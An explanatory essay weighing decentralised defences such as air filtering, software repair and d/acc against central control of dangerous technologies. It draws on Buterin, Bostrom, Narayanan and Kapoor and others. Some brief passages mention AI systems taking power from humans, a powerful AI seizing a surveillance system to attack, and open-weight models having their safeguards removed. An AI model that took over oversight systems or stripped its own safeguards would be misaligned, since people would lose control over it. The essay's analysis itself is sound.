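# Can cheap, widespread defences replace central control of dangerous technologies?

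## What it would mean for defence to replace control

A society can protect itself against the deliberate release of a dangerous pathogen in two broad ways. It can restrict who obtains the pathogen. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check who each customer is and compare the requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones. Or it can equip buildings with ventilation and air filters that remove enough of the pathogen from shared air that an infected visitor passes it on to few others. Screening requires somebody to draw up the list and nearly every supplier to follow it. To the extent that filters work, they work against pathogens from any source, including those missing from every list.

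Computer security and artificial intelligence (AI) present a similar choice. Governments and companies can try to limit who has hacking tools and the most capable AI models, or programmers can repair the flaws that those tools exploit. Restriction becomes harder as the means of attack become cheaper and easier to copy, so some technologists would put most of the effort into defences that everybody can have. Whether such defences could ever make restriction unnecessary depends partly on technology and partly on money and power.

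### The main terms

A *dangerous capability* is the knowledge, tools or AI system that would let its holder cause mass harm. *Proliferation* is the spread of such a capability to more people, groups or states. It can happen through theft, publication, falling prices or the release of an *open-weight model*, an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Under *central control*, a few authorities or companies decide who may hold or use a capability, and enforce those decisions. Examples include a ministry that licenses laboratories and an AI developer that serves only vetted customers.

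*Defensive technology* makes attacks less likely to succeed or less harmful, whoever the attacker is, whereas control restricts who can obtain a dangerous capability. Writers do not always draw this line in the same place. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on advanced AI, lists DNA screening and customer checks among the measures that make a society more resilient. Both restrict access, so they belong with control.

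The *offence-defence balance* comes from the study of war. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines it as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an army that costs $100 million can hold a province against anything smaller than a $300 million invasion, the ratio is three and the defender has the advantage. Outside war there is seldom any territory to take, but we can still ask how much a defender must spend to cancel what an attacker gains by spending a given amount. A field is *defence-dominant* if cancelling an attack costs less than mounting it.

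In practice the ratio is hard to define and measure. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that a single offense-defense balance for computer security is feasible or even desirable, because people use the phrase for several things: what each side spends, how much damage attacks do, how far one state can coerce another, and how much inconvenience defenders put up with, such as having to remember thirty passwords. Even spending is hard to estimate. Lohn cites earlier work he co-wrote in which estimates of the cost of offensive operations differed by six orders of magnitude.

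The balance between attack and defence also changes as both sides spend more. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, by Garfinkel and Dafoe, presents simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both, growing investment favours the attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high. The intuition for software is that a program has a limited number of flaws. When both sides search only a little, the attacker can find flaws that the defender has missed, but this becomes harder as they search more and fewer flaws remain undiscovered. The result depends on the defender fixing the flaws it finds, and on new flaws not appearing faster than old ones are fixed.

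### What "cheap" and "widespread" require

A defence counts as cheap here if it costs less at the margin than the attack it cancels. Suppose attackers can do more damage by spending another $1,000, and defenders can cancel that extra damage by spending another $200. Attackers would then lose any spending race, even if the total cost of defence were large. If defenders instead had to spend $1,000 to cancel what attackers could do with $200, a rich society might still choose to pay, since it has far more money and far more to lose than most of its potential attackers, but the burden would grow each time attackers spent more.

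A defence is widespread if it covers enough targets that attackers cannot simply choose the unprotected ones. This requirement can change the arithmetic of cheapness. A $1,000 filter looks like a bargain beside an attack that costs $50,000 to mount. If the attacker may pick any one of a million buildings, though, cancelling that attack takes a billion dollars' worth of filters, and the comparison has to start from that figure. (It need not end there, because the same filters also work against the next attack and against ordinary influenza.)

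The coverage a defence needs depends on the type of harm. An outbreak of an infectious disease shrinks when its *reproduction number*, the average number of people whom one infected person infects, is below one. If enough crowded rooms have air filters to bring the number below one, the filters also help people who spend their days in rooms without them. Computer intrusion often has no such threshold. A hospital that has not updated its software remains just as exposed when its neighbours update theirs, and perhaps becomes more exposed if attackers who are blocked elsewhere target it instead.

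The same problem arises when a single target has several ways in. An attacker might deceive an employee, with probability *a* of success, or exploit a software flaw, with probability *b*. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance of entry as 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). If both probabilities are 50%, the attacker gets in 75% of the time. A perfect defence against software flaws lowers this only to 50%.

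### A simple model of attacks

A short formula helps to compare control with defence:

successful attacks a year = capable actors × yearly chance that each one tries × share of attempts that defences miss

If there are 1,000 capable actors, each with a 1% chance of trying in a given year, and defences stop 99% of attempts, the expected numbers are ten attempts and 0.1 successes a year. Over ten years, the expected number of successes is one, and if attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. The table keeps the chance of trying at 1% and varies the number of actors and the share of attempts stopped.

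| Capable actors | Attempts stopped | Successes a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 1 | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.01 | about 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.01 | about 10% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.001 | about 1% |

Control lowers the number of actors, and defence lowers the share of attempts that get through. Because these terms multiply, a tenfold cut in either has the same effect. Each time the number of capable actors grows tenfold, defenders must therefore cut the share of attempts they miss tenfold just to keep the risk constant, going from 99% stopped to 99.9%, then to 99.99%. Even that constant risk may be too high. If one success means mass death, a 63% chance per decade is intolerable, and lowering it to 5% with 1,000 actors would take defences that stop about 99.95% of attempts. Restricting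 the capability to about 50 actors would have the same effect with defences left at 99%.

Models of this kind predate the current debate about AI. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, supposes that *E* independent entities can each end civilisation, each with yearly probability *P* of doing so. The chance of surviving *y* years is then (1 − *P*) raised to the power *Ey*, and the median survival time is roughly 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. For *E* he counted the scientists who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years, about 180,000 people. If each has a one in ten million chance per year of ending civilisation, the median is about 39 years. Using these scientists as a proxy assumes that there is a civilisation-ending technique, which nobody has yet described, and that all of them could develop and deliver it. Sotos also treats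 defence as a reduction in *E*. Adding a separate miss rate, the share of attacks that defences fail to stop, makes it possible to compare spending a given sum on restricting access with spending it on stopping attacks.

Risk modellers now use a finer breakdown. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success for nine kinds of cyberattack. They estimate that AI adds to the risk through all four factors, and none of them dominates. They asked cybersecurity experts for the figures in one scenario and used AI systems to simulate experts for the rest, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The pattern still matters for the table above, which assumes that defences stay equally effective as the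 number of actors grows. If the tools that create new attackers also make each attempt more likely to succeed, defenders have to improve just to keep their 99%.

Such a calculation can include control as a multiplier. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm from an AI model by a factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 for public access to a model on the developer's servers and less than 1 for vetted access. It can be more than 1 for open weights, because users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Their values are illustrative, and they call the evidence on the effect of release conditions the weakest part of their cyber model.

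### What the formula omits

The largest omission is the possibility that all defences fail together. Defences that stop 99% of attempts might let through one attempt in a hundred at random, or they might stop everything for 99 years and then all fail in the hundredth because they share a component. With ten attempts a year, both cases average 0.1 successes a year. In the second case, the chance of any success in a given decade is lower, at about 10%, but all ten attempts succeed in the year the defences fail. A society that could recover from one attack at a time might not recover from ten at once. Shared failures also weaken layered defences. Two barriers that each stop 90% of attempts will together stop 99% only if their failures are independent. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation neglects correlation between the stages of an attack.

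The formula also leaves out deterrence. It holds the chance of trying at 1%, although some attackers would give up if they expected to fail or be caught. The 1% is also an average, and the chance may vary greatly from person to person. It could describe 1,000 people who are all slightly dangerous, or ten who will certainly try every year and 990 who never will. In the second case, a licensing scheme could exclude 900 of the harmless people without reducing the risk, but would eliminate it by finding and excluding the ten.

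Deterrence between states can even make a partial improvement in defence unwelcome. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe model two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The best outcome comes when defence has a strong advantage. The worst comes when offence has a moderate advantage, because states then spend heavily on arms and still fight long, destructive wars. A shift from a strong offensive advantage to a moderate one would therefore leave both states worse off. This finding applies less to a lone attacker, who is not in an arms race.

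In the formula, every successful attack also counts the same, so a defence that reduces damage without stopping the attack makes no difference to the result. Bengio and colleagues sort protective measures by whether they help a society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. Stockpiled vaccines and offline copies of data don't prevent attacks, but if they cut the harm from each successful attack by 90%, they lower the expected harm as much as a tenfold fall in the number of successful attacks would. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well such measures work against AI-assisted attacks.

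### How a defence can itself depend on a centre

Defences can reach everyone and still rely on some central body, for money, for decisions or for surveillance.

Many defences are *public goods*, which markets undersupply because people can benefit from them without paying. A landlord who installs filters pays the whole cost but gets only a fraction of the benefit. Bengio and colleagues make the general point that individual parties underinvest in resilience because its benefits are diffuse. A government can pay for filters without gaining any control over who may study viruses.

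Widespread defences can also depend on central decisions. A building code requires owners to install ventilation, a regulator approves or refuses a vaccine, and a software company sends the same repair to millions of machines overnight. None of these decisions determines who may hold a dangerous capability, so they are not central control as defined above. But a mistake or abuse at the centre still affects everyone.

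A defence that has to detect an attack before it can respond needs some form of surveillance. This can mean looking only for the weapon, as when a laboratory tests sewage for a virus, or monitoring people, as when contact tracers record who met whom. AI may expand what both kinds of surveillance can do, and Bengio and colleagues note that systems that help governments make sense of vast streams of data could also be used for social control. If a defence worked only by watching everybody, replacing control with it would remove little of what people dislike about control.

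### Three answers, and an objection to the question

Some people expect cheap, widespread defences to make most restrictions unnecessary. They include Vitalik Buterin, whose d/acc programme aims to speed up protective technologies that do not concentrate power. Others think control is indispensable because some capabilities will be too destructive and too easy to use for any defence to be enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis lends support to this view. A third group wants temporary control to lengthen the adaptation buffer, the time available to prepare defences before a capability becomes widely available.

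All three positions assume that defence is worth having, but that depends on what is being defended. The blog post *Beyond Defensive Technology* argues that defensive technologies preserve the status quo, good or bad. Its main example is research on making AI models resistant to manipulation by their users. This research keeps criminals from misusing a model, but it would equally protect a dictator who installs AI monitoring software on every device in the country, because his subjects could no longer trick the software into leaving them alone. Encryption likewise protects both dissidents and child abusers. The post adds that protection can embolden those who have it. For example, a country with better bunkers may become more willing to start a war.

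The objection is stronger against some technologies than others. A tamper-proof monitoring system may help a tyrant a great deal, but clean air in a school gives a tyrant little special advantage. The post argues that most defensive technologies are beneficial on balance because people widely agree about what deserves protection. The objection also does not favour central control, because a regime that decides who may hold powerful tools can deny them to its opponents directly.

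## The case for decentralised defence

Vitalik Buterin created Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared ledger kept by many computers rather than run by a single company). In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), he sought a position between people who want AI to advance as fast as possible and people who want to slow it down, which he called d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy, and differential, meaning that some technologies should advance faster than others. His follow-up, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), summarises the core idea as building technologies that shift the offence-defence balance towards defence without handing more power to central authorities.

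He argues that a society where attack is easy ends either in catastrophe or under the rule of whoever can offer protection, while free and decentralised societies can survive where defence is easy. He concludes that people should steer technology towards defence, since they are able to.

### Why easy defence might favour free societies

Buterin expects that when attack is easy, a war of all against all will follow, and eventually rule by the strongest. People who cannot protect themselves have reason to accept a ruler who can, and that ruler may then stay in power permanently. If no such ruler emerges, the risk of catastrophe continues.

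Switzerland is Buterin's main example of the opposite condition. The cantons hold much of the power, referendums settle major questions, and many residents, according to *My techno-optimism*, do not know who the president is. He attributes the survival of such a loosely organised country partly to skilful politics and partly to mountains, which make invasion difficult. He makes the same point about geography with Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia where stateless peoples held out against the kingdoms of the plains, and with islands, which are easy to trade with but hard to invade. He contrasts these places with the Eurasian steppes, which have few natural barriers.

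These cases illustrate the claim but are weak evidence for it. Afghanistan is also mountainous and hard to conquer, but its governments are not generally considered liberal. Denmark is flat and democratic, though it relies on an alliance with much larger powers. Castles also made defence easier, but for lords who ruled over the peasants outside. Buterin acknowledges this, and says he wants defence like that of Switzerland and Zomia, not that of feudal lords. The examples therefore support a narrower claim, that easy defence helps free societies when it is also available to ordinary people.

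Buterin concluded from his experience with online communities that groups without a central authority find it much harder to punish what they think harmful than to reward what they think good. This suggests a mechanism that does not depend on terrain. He had advised Gitcoin Grants, which distributes money to projects around Ethereum according to how many people support each one and how much they give. When some of the highest payments went to Twitter influencers whom part of the community disliked, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, but lots of people hated the idea. He thinks the difficulty of punishing as a group is why even democratic organisations often leave punishment to a board.

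Defences reduce the number of such decisions a society has to make. If software is secure, police have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers. If vaccines arrive quickly, officials have less reason to go after people who spread a disease. On this argument, defence saves lives and also gives people fewer reasons to ask for a strong central authority.

### Can anyone steer technology towards defence?

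Buterin does not expect the pursuit of profit alone to produce the right technologies. He argues that people can deliberately change the direction of technology, and his two examples from environmental policy support this. Solar panels became cheap after decades of concern about the climate had led governments and companies to fund research. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to restrict the chemicals that damaged it, though this is better evidence for control than for defence.

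Steering also requires a way to tell defensive technologies from offensive ones. *My techno-optimism* concedes that the sorting will be imperfect. Nuclear weapons favour offence, for instance, while nuclear power favours neither side, and a technology's role may change over time. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen expects technologies to be harder to sort than that. He points out that many nuclear-armed countries describe their weapons as defensive, and that a group can kill people by withholding a vaccine, even though the vaccine is not a weapon. He finds it easier to ask whose interest a technology serves, though people who spread falsehoods often sincerely believe they are helping.

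The difficulty matters less when choosing what to fund than when choosing what to ban, because a funder can start with the clear cases, such as air filters, and skip the disputed ones.

### The four fields of defence

Buterin divides defensive technology by whether it protects physical things or information. Physical things can be large, as in ordinary military defence, or microscopic, as in biology. He divides the protection of information by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defence covers cases where agreement is easy, such as a break-in to a bank account, and information defence covers cases where it is harder, such as the spread of a disputed claim.

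| Field | Examples in *My techno-optimism* |
|---|---|
| Physical | Infrastructure that survives broken supply chains; satellite internet of the kind that kept Ukraine connected |
| Biological | Air filtering, cheap tests, early detection of outbreaks, vaccines that local laboratories can make from published instructions |
| Cyber | Secure chips in phones; browsers that stop one application from reading the rest of the computer; proofs of citizenship that do not reveal which citizen is asking |
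| Information | Community Notes, which adds corrections to social media posts when users from across the political spectrum approve them; prediction markets, in which people bet on future events |

Among physical defences, *My techno-optimism* calls resilient infrastructure more underrated than missile defence, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from disrupted supplies rather than the explosions. Information fits the programme least well. Buterin accepts that a person can hardly identify falsehoods alone and has to draw on the judgement of a large group. Any system that does this needs a rule for whose judgement counts, and whoever writes the rule gains some power over what other people believe.

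A short story in *d/acc: one year later* illustrates how cheap defences would work together. In 2042 a new virus appears. A day after scientists identify its genetic sequence, owners of pocket air testers can download an update that detects it. Laboratories expect instructions for making a vaccine within weeks. At first most people change nothing and rely mainly on filters and ventilation. As the outbreak goes on, about 60% wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home after a positive test. The reproduction number drops below one, and two months later the outbreak is over, although the same disease might have been five times worse than Covid twenty years earlier.

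Nobody in this scenario closes a school or orders anyone to take a vaccine. But the scenario assumes that 60% of people follow the routine, and it depends heavily on filters. Even if those people infected nobody, the other 40% would keep the outbreak growing unless filters had first brought the reproduction number below 2.5.

### Three programmes that Buterin rejects

Each part of d/acc has a rival position that leaves it out. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, celebrates technological progress in general, and some of its supporters want powerful AI in as many hands as possible. Buterin grants that spreading AI widely may prevent one group from ruling everybody. But if the technologies that spread favour attackers, people still face either catastrophe or a self-appointed protector. Spreading AI widely also does not stop AI systems from taking power from humans.

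Another programme would speed up defences but leave them under central control. Buterin objects mainly that the central authority is often a source of risk itself, and he also doubts that people want one. In nine small online polls, he asked whether respondents would prefer one body to have a monopoly on highly advanced AI with a ten-year lead, or a ten-year delay for everyone. A majority chose the delay in every poll, by at least two to one in seven of them. Nielsen observes that Buterin's followers are the people one would expect to oppose monopolies, since he founded a decentralised currency. Respondents also had no option to let everyone have the technology at once, so the polls are weak evidence about support for acceleration.

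The remaining programme combines decentralised defence with slower technological progress. Buterin objects that slowing down delays enormous benefits, and that it is unstable unless a totalitarian government enforces it, because anyone who secretly continues gets ahead. He accepts that restraint can work for a time, and cites the success so far in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

d/acc can also be criticised as unstable. A country that spends its research budget on defence might lose out to one that spends it on attack, unless the field is defence-dominant. Buterin's programme therefore depends on enough fields being defence-dominant, or on research that can make them so. The model by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe suggests that a partial shift towards defence can even make matters worse between states.

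### Armour for the sheep or a hunt for the wolves

Buterin states his preference for protecting potential victims most plainly in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), his reply to a scenario in which a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone. He writes that defence should be more of the "armor the sheep" kind and less of the "hunt down all the wolves" kind. Finding and stopping every potential attacker would take a single dominant power that watches everybody. No such power exists, and a state that tried to become one would alarm its rivals, who would arm in response. A powerful AI might also take over the surveillance system and use it to attack. Buterin wants societies to rely more on protection, but he does not claim that they can stop pursuing attackers altogether.

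Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied to the essay in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He also prefers armour where it is an option, but he argues that sometimes it isn't. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers because giving everyone body armour would not be feasible. He concludes that people should decide case by case. Buterin had conceded much of this in 2023, when he wrote that nobody wants a world in which everyone has to wear literal body armour. They disagree about how many of the serious dangers are like murder, where protecting everyone in advance isn't feasible.

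Body armour is a poor answer to murder, partly because of its cost. At $500 a vest, equipping 340 million Americans would cost $170 billion. The vests would still leave heads exposed, and most people wouldn't be wearing theirs when attacked. Catching murderers works fairly well. Killers often leave evidence, prison stops them from killing again, and the threat of prison deters some others. The police mostly arrive after the crime, but a society can survive that because one murder usually kills one person.

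So a danger resembles murder if armour is impractical, investigators can find the attacker, and society can withstand the attacks that happen before they do. Shootings and poisonings fit this description. Killings with small drones might too, if each attack killed few people, though a drone's operator would be harder to find than a knife attacker.

An engineered respiratory virus is different. Filters and ventilation protect people who have forgotten that they exist, which no vest can do. The attacker may also be impossible to identify, since, as *My techno-optimism* points out, somebody can release a virus without anyone being able to tell who made it. Even a successful investigation might end long after the virus had crossed every border. Attacks on widely used software differ from murder for another reason: once a programmer has repaired a flaw, it costs almost nothing to copy the repair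 to another million machines, whereas the millionth vest costs about as much as the first. (Somebody still has to install the repair.)

The murder analogy is least useful where no practical armour exists and one successful attack would be intolerable. Arresting the attacker afterwards would be too late, so authorities would have to prevent the attack by restricting the means or watching the people who might use them. Ordinary policing is little guide to whether that would work, because it tolerates a steady number of failures. But preferring armour does not help either if nobody knows how to make any. Kokotajlo regards superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, as an exception to any general preference for armour. He thinks the best strategy is to make sure that the most powerful systems at any time have good aims, even if weaker ones do not.

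### The argument that restricting AI models will fail

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favour defence over restriction, but they don't rely on Buterin's theory of free societies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they contrast nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI models, with resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They expect nonproliferation to fail because the knowledge needed to build models is widespread and the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling. Keeping models scarce would require extraordinary cooperation between governments, and if safety depended on scarcity, a single leak could undo it. Restriction would also leave fewer companies supplying models, so a flaw in one product could affect many users.

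Narayanan and Kapoor add that a model often lacks the information to detect misuse. A marketer and a fraudster may make the same request for a persuasive email. They would therefore put most defences where attacks arrive. Email providers can filter fraudulent messages and browsers can block fraudulent sites, whether an AI model or a person wrote the text.

The email example favours their case because good filters already exist and a missed message seldom does great damage. A model that helped somebody design a pathogen would be harder to deal with downstream, since few buildings have comparable protection against pathogens. Their position also rests on a forecast that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. Buterin thinks AI may be a new kind of mind and not just another technology, but he agrees with them on resilience. This suggests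 that the case for resilience does not depend on one view of AI, although the time available to build it depends on which view is right.

### How Buterin's position has developed

In 2023 Buterin doubted that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check. He thought the strongest might improve itself and pull ahead, and he had learned from Ethereum that keeping power dispersed takes constant work. One program once ran on more than 70% of the computers that maintain the network, and its share fell below 45% only after deliberate effort. In a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8% or 9%, slightly lower than his estimate a year earlier. He said he also took seriously the danger of a totalitarian world government built on AI.

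By July 2025 Buterin was giving more weight to spreading AI. He argued that defence is unrealistic precisely in worlds where one actor gets far ahead and nobody else roughly keeps up, so spreading technology becomes important for maintaining a balance of power. He did not conclude that speeding up the most advanced AI is good just because its developer publishes it. In December 2025 he went further in an essay on the balance of power. According to Cryptonewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*, he proposed making the diffusion of technology mandatory, along with "adversarial interoperability", which means building products that work with a dominant company's products without its permission. Mandatory diffusion is hard to reconcile with decentralisation because it requires an authority strong enough to impose it on the strongest companies.

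In 2026, Buterin has changed what he emphasises more than what he proposes. In February, he objected to a developer's autonomous AI agent, saying that lengthening the "feedback distance" between people and AI is bad for the world (ForkLog, *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*). This continues his earlier preference for AI as a tool that people direct. In May, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discussed what he calls sanctuary technology, meaning systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away individual freedom.

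### Who would produce the defences?

Nielsen calls d/acc an attractive and optimistic vision. He objects that Buterin says profit will not lead to the right technologies but never specifies how markets should change so that it would. Climate policy at least has a candidate for such a change, a price on carbon. Safety is in some respects a public good, and Nielsen thinks appealing to developers' values may not be enough to supply it. His example is Covid vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He believes the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times the profit.

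Buterin's essay of January 2025 offers a partial answer, proposing legal liability and new ways to fund public goods. It also argues that many technologies that help people survive have other uses. Solar panels and batteries, for example, supply power when the grid fails and produce cheap electricity the rest of the time. Where customers will pay for the everyday use, the market supplies the defence as a by-product. Everyday demand won't do much to fund a vaccine against a disease that nobody has yet caught. Buterin acknowledges that decentralisation makes the funding problem worse, because many businesses make their money from the central points of control that he wants to remove. He notes that the leading projects in most d/acc fields are proprietary.

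Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, raised the same supply problem in the discussion that Kokotajlo opened. He asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it beforehand. One missing product does not prove a general rule, but it is what one would expect if such preparation is a public good.

Even a well-funded defence may be less decentralised than it looks. Nielsen points out that he is legally free to modify his open-source browser but in practice has to take what its makers give him, because few people have the skill and time to change it. AI that can rewrite software on request might give users back some control over it. He expects the effect to be modest, because specifying exactly what a program should do is also a difficult skill.

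Nielsen's largest reservation concerns what he calls recipes for ruin, technologies that could threaten civilisation and would be trivial to make if we knew how. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist. If some do, he considers it a good start that leaves out the central long-run problem of how to avoid discovering them. He suspects that the only sensible way to govern such knowledge is to remain ignorant of it. That would require someone to decide which research to avoid before anyone knew for certain what it would find, and to get everyone else to comply.

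## The case for central control, and its record

Nielsen's worry about recipes for ruin resembles an earlier argument by Nick Bostrom, who compares invention to drawing balls from an urn in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck. It cannot put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things.

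### A world of easy nuclear weapons

Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, their students would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly. A ban on making glass would have left old panes and fragments everywhere. Sooner or later, in Bostrom's scenario, people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom, or to see what would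 happen.

Bostrom generalises from this example to the hypothesis that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall in world output of more than 50% lasting over a decade.

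The default condition has three features. States cannot police their territory well enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that nearly everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

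Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. None of the three features concerns defensive technology, so if defences were good enough, the world could remain semi-anarchic and survive, and the hypothesis would be false. d/acc depends on the hypothesis being false in this way. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability can close once protection becomes affordable, and recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. But he doubts that these measures would be enough where protection takes much longer to develop than the weapon, or where attackers keep the advantage permanently.

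### From a few destroyers to preventive policing

Some of the dangers he considers come from states that have reason to strike first, or from billions of people who each do slight damage, as with greenhouse gases. Watching individuals would do little to stop a state from striking first, and it is seldom needed to limit the damage that billions of people do together. The case for watching individuals rests on technologies that make mass destruction easy for small groups.

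The more damage a weapon can do, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same group could instead use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out such an attack and could not be deterred. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. He suggests that halving the number of willing attackers might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many it would take to devastate civilisation. The number might range from one to thousands depending on the technology, and Bostrom spreads his uncertainty evenly over several orders of magnitude.

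To see where such a figure comes from, suppose that the number of attackers needed could be anything from one to 100,000, with a 20% chance of falling within each of the five tenfold steps in that range. Halving the number of attackers is equivalent to moving down about 0.3 of a step, so it lowers the risk by about six percentage points. A defence that stops half of all attacks would lower it by the same amount. Under this much uncertainty, both control and defence have to improve by several factors of ten to make a large difference.

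Bostrom then considers other remedies. Secrecy fails if other people can rediscover the secret. Restricting materials fails if they are already widely available, and punishment does not deter people who are ready to die. The remaining option is to stop attackers while they prepare, which requires the state to know what everybody is doing.

Bostrom describes a surveillance system he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send a continuous recording to AI systems. If the software detects suspicious activity, an officer watches the recording and can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom estimates that monitoring the whole world would cost $140 a person a year, less than 1% of world output. He chose the tag's Orwellian name as a reminder of how people could use the system.

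### What Bostrom claims about surveillance

Bostrom writes that civilisation would need real-time surveillance of the whole world to have a *general* ability to survive inventions of this type. He calls this a considerable reason to develop surveillance, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not say whether it outweighs the reasons against, though some readers take the panopticon for a recommendation. The system would need to suppress only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. Even in the example of a pathogen that kills billions, he asks for surveillance "or whatever other mechanisms are necessary" to prevent misuse almost perfectly.

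His practical suggestions are much more modest. They include background checks for staff in some laboratories, better tracking of equipment, and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored suppliers. He warns that these measures would cover only some dangers, and perhaps only temporarily.

He also admits that surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion, help an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people afraid to say anything unconventional. If a harmful ideology took control of a world government, there might be no independent country left to show an alternative.

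Bostrom objects to waiting until a dangerous invention appears before building a surveillance system, because a reliable system would take many years to build and the warning might last only days or hours. For example, a blogger could explain how to turn a laboratory's newly published result into a weapon. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He concedes that this too makes oppression more likely, since somebody could later switch it on. One safeguard would be to require the consent of several independent parties before the system could operate.

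Whether to build a surveillance system early depends heavily on the warning time, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such an invention will appear, and that the system would always prevent the catastrophe if it were ready, but that having it creates a 5% chance of permanent tyranny, which counts as equally bad. Building now then carries a 5% risk of disaster. Waiting until the invention appears carries a 2.4% risk if the system would come too late in one case out of five, and 5.25% if it would come too late in half of them. The numbers are invented, but even a modest risk of tyranny can outweigh the benefit of building early unless the warning is likely to be very short.

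### Who would attack, and who could

Critics, including the economist Robin Hanson in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), responded to a draft of the paper before it appeared in a journal. One common objection is that hardly anybody wants to kill billions of people. Terrorists usually want something like territory or a change of government, which they would not get by killing their own supporters. The few people who want everyone dead for its own sake may also struggle to recruit and organise others.

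This lowers the number of attackers, but the argument can hold even if very few people are willing to attack. Suppose one person in a hundred million is willing, or about 80 people worldwide. If 10,000 people have the capability, and they are as likely to be willing as anyone else, the chance that any of them is willing is about 0.01%. If a billion people have it, about ten of them would be willing. The rarity of willing people is therefore reassuring only while the capability is also rare. Willingness and capability may also go together, because a group that wants to cause mass death can recruit or train experts.

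The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists. In 1995 it released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring over 5,000. Two years earlier it had sprayed anthrax bacteria over part of Tokyo, but no one is known to have died, because the strain was a harmless one used to vaccinate animals. Some people doubt that biological attacks are becoming easy, and they cite failures like this. Published instructions leave out much of what laboratory workers learn by practice, such as how to recognise that a culture has gone wrong.

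AI may weaken this barrier. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that AI could guide an attacker through designing a biological weapon, buying the materials and releasing it. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some AI systems without biological safeguards already outscore experts on numerous virology tests. Answering test questions is easier than growing a virus, so these results do not show that a novice could succeed where the cult failed. Attackers' lack of skill has worked as a form of control that nobody had to enforce, but the results suggest that it would be unwise to rely on it indefinitely.

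### Surveillance as a catastrophe in its own right

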